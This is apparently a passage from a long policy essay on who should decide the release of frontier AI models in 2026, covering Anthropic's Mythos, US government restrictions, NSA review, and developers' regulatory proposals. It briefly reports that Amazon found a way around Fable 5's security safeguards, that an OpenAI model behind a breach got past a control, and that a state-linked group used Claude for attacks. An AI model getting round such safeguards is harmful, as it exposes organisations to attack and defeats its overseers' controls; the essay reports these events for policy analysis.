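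Nozick himself limited ownership rights, arguing that someone who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water. Anthropic's position in April was a little like this, but only until others had comparable models.

### Which hospitals get protection first

The claim that refusal leaves people no worse off is weakest when the developer gives a capability to some defenders and not to others. Suppose two companies make record-keeping software, each used in 100 hospitals, and a criminal gang attacks five hospitals from each group every year. A developer gives one company early access to its model. That company repairs its software so well that the gang stops attacking its hospitals and attacks ten in the other group instead. Those hospitals' yearly risk doubles from 5% to 10%, although their own software has not changed. They would have been safer if the developer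 had kept the model from everyone.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied public records of software flaws and found that early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled firms' disclosures compared with those of Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access also fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms disclosed many more flaws. The number of exploited flaws did not change.

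Mosk also found a change that helped the firms left out. Independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws had less to find in the partners' software. Those who had worked only on that software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Attackers could also shift to other companies' products, but comparing the two groups of firms can't by itself show whether they did. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic did not choose its partners at random and disclosing a flaw does not necessarily protect users.

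Choosing who goes first is a familiar problem in medicine. American transplant surgeons know best whether a patient would survive an operation, but they don't each decide who should get the next kidney. A national network sets the order by published rules that the public can comment on, so a patient who has to wait can at least find out why. Surgeons contribute their expertise by helping to shape the rules and by judging each patient.

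Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* grants that Anthropic appears to be acting responsibly, but objects that under Project Glasswing a private company decides by itself which of the world's essential systems get protection first. If the company misses a flaw in the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the harm falls on "people who never had a say". The essay expects regulation eventually, but for now it mostly calls for information, such as independent audits and a requirement to publish figures on how well the models perform. Anthropic had not published, for example, how often Mythos Preview reported flaws that did not exist.

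Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* focuses more on what the next company might do. If Anthropic had decided to release the model widely, no government could have stopped it, so the public was, in the article's words, "relieved—rather than protected". The article argues that regulators should be able to pause a release. That power would protect people from a reckless developer, but it wouldn't help the hospitals in Schneier's complaint, because a developer that withholds a model and picks a few partners has made no wide release to pause.

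A further objection is that no neutral principle could guide the choice of partners. A developer that decided to favour democracies would have to judge which countries were democratic enough, what to do about an ally that was becoming less so, and which side to supply when two groups each claimed to be the government. A more modest rule, such as giving access to credible defenders, raises similar problems. An American company may think first of the firms that run infrastructure Americans use, while a citizen of a smaller country may think first of its national cybersecurity agency. On this view, choosing well requires political judgements that no company has the standing to make. Better information or a power to pause would therefore not be enough, and someone outside the company would have to set the criteria.

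All three objections can be sound even if Anthropic chose well. They support the claim that people whose safety depends on who gets protected first can reasonably ask for the reasons behind that order and for some way to challenge it. They do not establish the stronger claim that any particular hospital had a right to Mythos.

### People who bear the risk but have no vote

Democratic control of release decisions would not settle which public should make them. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, but the software that Mythos Preview can attack is used almost everywhere.

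Some political theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Releasing a model that can attack every major operating system would affect nearly everyone alive. Other theorists would give a say only to people whom a decision binds, as a law binds a country's residents. A US law on AI releases would bind American companies, so on this view Americans would decide, and a nurse in Nairobi whose hospital went offline in an attack would gain no say.

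Companies abroad quickly noticed that they depended on Anthropic's choice. Ten days after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that Indian payment firms including Razorpay and Pine Labs wanted to test their systems with the model. Payment Expert (2026) found that European banks feared lacking the defensive insight available to American firms. These requests suggest a limit to the argument that everyone benefits when the largest software makers go first. A repair to Firefox protects a user in Mumbai as soon as she installs it, but it doesn't protect payment software that only Indian firms maintain.

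In *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, Gorsky (2026) found no African government, operator or university among the known members of Project Glasswing, and wrote that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change this. Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot check whether any are African. Gorsky also estimates that the Chinese company Huawei built 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Anthropic bars Chinese-owned firms from all its models. A restriction aimed at China may therefore leave African phone users relying on equipment whose maker has weaker tools for finding flaws.

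Anthropic has a serious reason for the restriction. Gorsky recounts that in 2025 the company caught a group using Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The case for excluding a hostile government is strong, but it is weaker for excluding people who merely use equipment from that government's country, and they can do least about it. The programmer Armin Ronacher thinks American discussion of AI safety hides this kind of choice. Ronacher says the discussion begins with the good of humanity but turns to keeping the technology out of the wrong hands whenever regulation comes up, on the assumption that the United States is morally superior.

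People abroad can also lose access they already have. After the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Fortune (2026) described alarm among European politicians, some of whom had feared such a "kill switch". This is close to Pettit's central case, because these users had an option that someone else could remove at will. But Woodward and Rogoyski add that losing a frontier model is a growing danger more than an immediate one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

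Giving every country a vote on each release would be unworkable, and some governments would use early access to a model to prepare attacks. But people abroad could still have a claim to something less than a vote. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argues that governance is partly about who gets early warning, who can take part in evaluating a model, and who can prepare before the risks spread. A developer could warn a foreign hospital about a flaw without giving it the model. Even access would help little where few people could operate the model, and Gorsky counts fewer than 300,000 cybersecurity professionals in all of Africa.

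### Whom Americans trust to decide

Public acceptance is easier to measure than the right to decide, at least in the United States. RAND, a policy research organisation, asked Americans about it in spring 2025 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). Gallup did the same later that year (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger survey from the polling firm YouGov. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) are more recent.

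| Survey | People asked | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March and April 2025 | As AI systems become more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" | "None of the above" was the most common answer; partnerships led the other options |
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative sample of US adults, 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety before release? (More than one answer possible) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
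| Anthropic | 51,993 people in the US aged 16 or over, November and December 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18 and 19 June 2026 | Who should have the final say when government and AI companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
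| Morning Consult | US adults, 2026 | Who can be trusted to use AI responsibly? (Net trust) | AI companies −14, federal government −28 |

(The questions in the table are paraphrases, apart from the words in quotation marks.)

Verasight came closest to testing the fifth premise. Only 15% of respondents chose the answer in favour of companies, which included the reason that "they understand the technology better than regulators". The answer in favour of government included no such reason, and 49% chose it. Democrats and Republicans barely differed, with 53% and 52% preferring the government. The survey took place a week after the government had restricted Anthropic's models, so some respondents may have been thinking of that dispute, but most probably were not. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if "the model" was safe, 56% said they did not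 know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

Americans seem to prefer experts to companies or governments, provided the experts are independent. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, people ranked technology companies fourth among those who should determine its development, behind two kinds of scientific organisation and government regulators. But no survey in the table shows whom people would count as independent. Olson reports that sceptics in the industry distrust METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and it is unclear whether respondents who chose "independent experts" had such an organisation in mind.

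The ranking also changes with the question. People rank the federal government above AI companies when asked who should settle a dispute, but below them when asked who can be trusted to use AI responsibly. These answers are compatible, since someone may doubt that officials would use AI well and still want them to be able to overrule a company. Wording also matters in surveys more favorable to government oversight. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about oversight in several ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78% (*The AI Safety Majority*). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate.

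Better polling would still not show who has the right to decide. If a majority trusted Anthropic one month and distrusted it the next, the company would not gain a right and then lose it. A poll also binds nobody, so respondents don't have to live with the result. They don't have to hear the other side either, and they can answer only the question the pollster chose. Voters may be no better informed, but they know their votes will give someone power, which they can take away at the next election.

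Polls can still provide some evidence about whether a claim to expertise passes Estlund's test. He asks what reasonable people could accept, not what they do accept, since many people may reject a claim because they have never heard a good argument for it. But when only 15% of nearly 52,000 people surveyed trust AI companies to make these decisions, a developer can hardly assume that its claim to expertise is beyond reasonable dispute. The figure is more credible because Anthropic paid for the survey and published a result that counts against its own industry.

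All of these respondents live in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that people in Southeast Asia trust their own governments to regulate AI much more than North Americans and Europeans do. An American majority in favour of federal control is therefore weak evidence of whom Indonesians would choose, and Americans could not consent to a risk on Indonesians' behalf even if they all agreed.

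## The US government's part in release decisions since June 2026

About half of Americans want the government to have the final say when it disagrees with an AI company about safety, according to Verasight's June survey. By the time of the survey, the government had begun to use such a power. Since June 2026, federal officials have examined unreleased models, issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and helped decide who could use others.

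Neither public office nor expertise by itself gives someone the right to make a release decision. Four questions help to judge each decision. Did the law authorise it? Did the people who made it have the technical knowledge they needed? Did they publish their criteria and reasons? Could those affected appeal?

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April was well informed. It needed no special legal authority, because a company may decline to sell what it has made. Anthropic published its reasons, but organisations it did not give access to had no formal way to appeal. A government should meet a higher standard on legal authority, openness and appeal, because it can compel people who disagree with it.

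### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed signing a similar order, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The two versions differ mainly in how long the government may have exclusive access to a model. The signed order allows 30 days, while the earlier draft allowed up to 90 and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

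The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Developers' participation is voluntary, and this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release.

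The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the public then waits. The order also defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus would not be covered.

The order needed no new law because a president can tell his own agencies to offer a voluntary service. But the order gives little help to anyone who disputes a result. Officials may share their assessments with developers but keep the tests secret. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have to persuade the NSA to change its assessment.

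Trump gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review. The government made its most forceful decisions in June, before the review existed.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then switched both off for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's security safeguards. The Stimson Center says Amazon took the matter to senior White House officials.

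The June executive order authorised no compulsory restrictions, so it was not the legal basis for the directive, but Trump had left the agencies' other powers untouched. The Center for AI Safety describes the directive as an export control but does not name the statute. It is most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department restrict exports of sensitive technology. The department's regulations treat giving such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export.

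If officials relied on that Act, they used a real legal power in an unusual way. A foreigner who sends questions to Fable never receives the model's weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported. Anthropic might have asked a court to settle this, but the Act exempts such decisions from most of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can appeal within the department, but Anthropic negotiated instead.

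The directive's technical basis is also in dispute. Anthropic called the flaw "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and reached much the same conclusion. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

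The officials had reason to worry, since the flaw led Anthropic to build a new system for detecting and blocking such attempts. Stamos's evidence counts more against the size of their response than against their concern. If other public models, including Chinese ones, gave the same help, withdrawing Fable protected very few people. The officials published no assessment that would let anyone compare their reasoning with his.

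On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed offline. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, but Anthropic knew who the Mythos users were, whereas anyone could have signed up for Fable and tried the trick that Amazon had found.

The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order stating that it did not authorise compulsory approval. Lutnick also reportedly wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to look for security risks in its models, tell the government about malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. Anthropic got its models back with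 continuing obligations that appear in no published rule. Other developers can't tell whether they would have to accept the same ones.

### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on the day that Mythos returned. At the administration's request, it gave the model only to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. The administration was asking for more caution than OpenAI's framework required. The company had concluded that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold, although it acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks.

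OpenAI complied but said it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". It called the restriction a short-term step and said it was working with the government on a repeatable process for later models. Anthropic also wanted consistent standards, including a shared way for the industry to judge the severity of flaws in a model's safeguards. Both companies objected more to improvised decisions than to government involvement. They also had a commercial interest in releasing their models sooner.

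The government needs no statute to make a request, and a company that receives one has no order to challenge. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but two weeks earlier the government's action had taken a competitor's newest models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

The US Supreme Court dealt with this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it thought unsuitable for young people, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but distributors stopped selling the titles, and the Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship. Judges might not treat access to an AI model as they treat access to a book, but the case shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a company was formally free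 to refuse.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing company by company who got the newest model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. The customers who were turned away knew even less about the decisions than OpenAI did, because they knew neither the criteria nor who had applied them.

### The trusted partners

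The government's role in choosing users grew over the summer. In July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, through a programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies' own partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak now needed official approval. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

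Both accounts could be partly true. The June order invited developers to choose partners together with the government. A developer may join such a scheme freely and then find that officials insist on the final say. But if companies believed that refusing would bring another directive like June's, calling the scheme voluntary would be misleading. Written rules on what happens to a company that declines would help settle this.

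The administration finished its rules on time, on 1 August, but did not publish them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed them to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Other businesses wanted to join the list of trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

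On 9 September, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts. It asked for the standards, the requirements and an account of how the process works, partly because Congress was considering laws on the same subject and could not see what the administration was already doing.

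A hospital that wanted early access to a model was in a worse position in September than in April. In April it could at least write to Anthropic, which had announced the programme and described the kind of organisation it was looking for. By September it might also need approval from government officials whose criteria it could not see.

### The White House Accord

Trump hosted the leaders of the main US AI companies on 29 September and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

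The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which Deutscher (2026) describes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. A company should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and that block cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run the controls, an outside auditor should check that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee both. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

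Deutscher notes that the leading companies already had controls of this kind, and that the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past one of them. Outside auditors and independent directors could make such failures harder to ignore. But the companies would appoint the auditors, and none of the four layers gives the government a role in release decisions.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it is not legally enforceable. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal policy of industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". David Sacks welcomed it as a sign that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

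The accord is the most open of the administration's measures, since anyone can read it, and it requires the least. On its own, it would give the impression that Washington had left release decisions to the companies.

### The NSA's reviews

On 6 December VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows their release. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or his sources. The models could include Fable and Mythos, whose withdrawal was already public, or they could all be models that are not publicly known.

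Two days later the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". In *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, Lotz (2026) quotes the agency as saying it works with the companies to protect their models, research and staff from foreign spies. The quoted statement does not mention rejected models. An agency could block a release without slowing research, so the denial doesn't settle whether VandeHei was right.

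The NSA's involvement provides some of the knowledge that release decisions need. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking systems with them. Its mathematicians can also assess discoveries such as the withheld weaknesses in cryptography. Its knowledge of biology is less certain, and the June order doesn't require any.

However, the NSA's conflict of interest over cryptography extends to software, because it often breaks into foreign computers through software flaws that the makers don't know about. Under the June order, the NSA could have a model that is very good at finding such flaws up to 30 days before any software company does. When a federal agency finds a flaw, officials from several agencies decide whether to report it to the maker or keep it for spying. The NSA runs the secretariat for this process, whose charter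 the White House published in 2017. The June order provides for limits on how the government uses a developer's model, but outsiders would have to read the framework to learn whether the NSA may use one to look for flaws it wants to keep.

### What is in force in December

The restrictions on Fable, Mythos and Sol have ended, and no federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The June order provides for voluntary review, but the government had not published the framework for it by early September. The companies made promises in the accord, and Anthropic reportedly also made promises to the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department presumably still has whatever power it used in June. Trump has chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force on AI, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced the choice.

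A developer can therefore release a model lawfully without asking anyone in Washington, but it would be taking a risk that it can't measure.

| Decision | Legal basis | Published criteria and reasons | Appeal | Technical knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April | A company's right not to sell | Reasons, but only broad criteria for choosing partners | None documented | Strong on the model, weaker on some of the systems at risk |
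| Voluntary review under the June order | The president's authority over his agencies | Outline only; tests classified | No enforceable right | Strong on hacking |
| Foreign nationals barred from Fable and Mythos, June | Reportedly export control | A general concern, but no published standard | Limited, if officials used export law | Disputed |
| Sol restricted to approved customers, June | A request | None for choosing customers | No order to challenge | Unclear who judged |
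| Models reportedly rejected after NSA scrutiny | Unknown | None | Unknown | Probably strong on hacking |

### What a government adds

The best argument for the government's role is that its officials answer to people outside the company. Voters elected the president, the Senate confirmed Lutnick, and Congress can question both and change the law. Nobody outside Anthropic's ownership and governance structure can dismiss Amodei. Government involvement therefore addresses much of the objection that developers impose risks on people who had no say, at least for people who can vote in American elections.

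Officials also know things that companies don't. In the earlier example of an attack on a power grid, the largest uncertainty was whether a capable group would try. The NSA intercepts the communications of such groups and may know that one of them is preparing an attack or has already stolen a model. It can't always tell the developer how it knows, so a developer might reasonably accept a delay without hearing the full reasons.

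A government can also stop every American company at once, which no developer can do. In the example of the unilateralist's curse, there was about a 41% chance that at least one of five developers, each deciding separately, would wrongly release a harmful capability. If a reviewer who also errs 10% of the time, independently of the developers, can block all five, the chance falls to about 4%. If one developer stays out of the review, the chance is about 13%, because no one can block that developer's mistakes.

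This is an argument for compulsory review, but the June order makes review voluntary. A drawback of compulsory review is that the same reviewer would wrongly block a useful capability 10% of the time, while five developers deciding separately would almost never all withhold it. An American reviewer also can't block a Chinese developer or recall open weights.

### Favour, size and nationality

Officials who can hold up a release can also use that power to punish a company. The Stimson Center raised this concern because the June directive followed Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. During that dispute, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic went to court. Some of the president's allies blamed Amodei for causing Washington's alarm.

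OpenAI had better relations with the administration but faced a restriction too, which is some evidence that officials were worried about hacking and not only about Anthropic. However, Anthropic got a directive that took its models offline, while OpenAI negotiated a limited launch. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since Fable was already public and had a known flaw, while Sol had not yet come out. Without a published standard, outsiders can't check whether officials treated similar cases alike, so even a fair decision looks suspicious to people who already distrust the administration.

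Government ownership of AI companies could make the problem worse. Trump has suggested that the government own part of the leading ones, and the Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI was considering giving it a 5% stake, under a proposal in which other developers would do the same. If the government owned shares in some developers while reviewing every developer's models, it would have the kind of conflict of interest that makes people distrust companies.

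Large companies can also cope with review more easily. If review delays a startup's only product by 30 days, the startup may earn nothing for a month, while OpenAI goes on selling its older models. Most startups will never build a model capable enough to qualify for review, but a small developer that hasn't seen the framework can't be sure its model won't qualify when it plans a release or talks to investors. Developers of open-weight models also face the risk that a trusted partner could pass on the weights early. The coalition warned in its letter that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them and encourage regulatory capture.

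Foreigners affected by these decisions have no vote in the US. The June directive excluded them by nationality, including those who worked for American hospitals or security firms. The Stimson Center expects some countries to respond by choosing AI from elsewhere, probably China. It also objects that controlling access takes attention from repairing weak systems. Trump's June order gave new duties to CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, while his administration proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by $700 million. Delaying a model gives defenders time, and CISA is one of the bodies that would help small utilities and hospitals use that time.

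### What secrecy takes away

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. At one point Rex decides to judge disputes by a code he keeps secret, and his subjects object that they can't follow rules they aren't allowed to read. Fuller thought that a ruler who fails completely in any of these ways has made no law at all, however wise the ruler's decisions are.

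The administration has better reasons for secrecy than Rex did. If it published its tests, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile governments would learn which attacks American officials fear most. But an examiner can publish what a driving test covers without announcing the route. Officials could likewise publish what makes a model a covered frontier model, who decides, how long a review takes and what a trusted partner has to show, while keeping the test problems classified.

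Secrecy also weakens each of the government's advantages over a company. Voters can't hold a president to account for rejecting a model if they never learn that he did, or for approving a dangerous one if they don't know that officials examined it. Other developers who don't hear that a model was rejected may spend months building the same thing. Outside specialists can't try to catch the NSA's mistakes, as Stamos did with the directive on Fable.

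The government has so far explained its decisions less well in public than the company whose judgement it replaced. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview was incomplete, but it was detailed enough for AISI, Epoch AI and sceptics such as Fort to test parts of it. When the government approved Sol's first customers, it published nothing they could test. VandeHei calls the NSA's involvement "smart, proactive thinking", but his readers can't judge for themselves whether the models were dangerous or the rejections justified.

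## Proposals for making release decisions answerable to the public

In June 2026, while officials were deciding about Fable, Mythos and Sol case by case, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for putting such decisions under standing rules. Meta followed with its own statement in August, and Microsoft had proposed a licensing scheme in 2023. The plans can be compared by who sets the threshold of acceptable risk, who establishes the facts, who can stop a release, who can appeal, and who pays.

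### What the developers propose

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that government should be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The rules proposed in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. It would publish the results and have at least one independent evaluator review its risk assessment.

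A government agency would then look for violations, such as a company skipping a report, choosing an evaluator with a conflict of interest, or giving the evaluator too little time or access. The agency might also learn that the company or its evaluator had found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. It could seek fines, bar the company from releasing further models until the company had corrected the problem, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

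Anthropic offers these powers as options, along with several limits on them. One limit would make the agency go to court for every remedy. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, so if its staff thought a model dangerous and the evaluator disagreed, the agency could do nothing. The framework also doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a release. With all these limits, the agency would mostly act after a dangerous release, by punishing it and preventing the next one. Anthropic wants the limits because it fears overbroad power, and the June directive against its models gives it some reason to. Under these rules, the agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a company could quickly challenge its decisions in court.

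OpenAI wants Congress to eventually require a government evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. In its June blueprint, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces with commentary, the company proposes giving this work to an enlarged Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

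Khan objects that such a regime "binds least when capacity is thinnest", because an overworked CAISI would miss more deadlines. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. She grants that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to avoid a single government censor, but points out that a catastrophe can't be prevented by publishing a warning or undone by suing afterwards.

OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* reports that the company has also pressed for CAISI to have a central role in choosing which models need review. The June order gives that choice to the NSA's director. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) writes for OpenAI that democratic governments, "not solely" developers, should make the critical decisions. Under the blueprint, a democratic government would write the rules, but the developer would still make each release decision.

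Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulator, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Industry representatives and independent directors would sit on its board. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework and applied appropriate standards. Professional audit firms would check once a year whether the developer had followed the framework.

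A company with a lax framework could therefore pass an audit by following it. The public would not see the audits, since the final reports would go to FARO in confidence after the company had a chance to fix the problems. Google expects FARO to develop its own technical standards in time, and audits could then test models against those. It compares FARO with bodies that enforce binding rules on their members, but it doesn't specify whether FARO could reject an attestation and stop a release. FARO's best feature may be its budget, because it could pay specialists the market rate, which government agencies rarely can.

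Microsoft's plan is the oldest and strictest. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) called for a new regulator that would license both the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them. Under OpenAI's plan, a model can be released if CAISI runs out of time, but under Microsoft's it could not be released until the regulator granted a licence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate committee for a licensing agency in the same month that Microsoft published its plan, but OpenAI's blueprint asks for less.

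Meta rejects a fixed period of review before release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues in *The Future is for Everyone* that delaying American models "even by a month" could make the country lose its lead. He also thinks wide access is safer. One person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, he writes, but if everyone had such a tool, defenders would use it to harden every system. Project Glasswing's record counts against this claim about defenders, at least for now, because volunteers have repaired flaws far more slowly than models have found them.

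Zuckerberg instead proposes giving the government partly trained versions of new models, along with engineers to help it repair critical systems. This could give defenders a head start without delaying anyone, and would be useful under any of the other plans. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that the finished one has, and officials who found something alarming could not stop the release. Meta has instead given its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg encourages other companies to do the same, though he controls most of the votes that elect Meta's directors.

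| Plan | Who sets the threshold | Who establishes the facts | Who can stop a release | Who can appeal | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's agency | The law, in general terms; evaluators apply it | The developer and an independent evaluator | The agency, perhaps only through a court | The developer | Possibly government or a common industry fund |
| OpenAI's CAISI | The developer | CAISI and outside assessors | Only the developer | Nobody needs to, as CAISI can't block | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for auditors |
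| Google's FARO | The developer at first, FARO later | The developer and audit firms | Unclear | The developer can answer findings before they are final | The industry |
| Microsoft's licence | The regulator | The developer and outside testers | The regulator | Usually the applicant, under licensing laws | Often the applicant, through fees |
| Meta's board review | Meta's independent directors | Meta | Meta | Nobody outside Meta | Meta |

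Anthropic's framework lets a developer challenge the agency in court but gives no such right to a hospital that thinks the agency should have acted. It would preserve people's right to sue under state law, but that helps only after harm has occurred. None of the five plans would help a hospital get early access to a model, because they address whether a model is released and not who receives it first.

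The companies also disagree about what a federal law should replace. OpenAI (2026) wants it to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own framework. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before CAISI had the methods and staff to take over.

### Evaluators inside the company

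Outsiders can't apply any threshold unless they know what a model can do and how its developer is running it. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to find this out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model as it develops during training, follow the decisions about it and question the staff.

In October six employees of METR moved into Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them desks, equipment and the use of internal tools. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

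Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can make METR remove some of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which would be a good reason whether a company was worried about safety or about its lead. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much is missing but can't check the reasoning.

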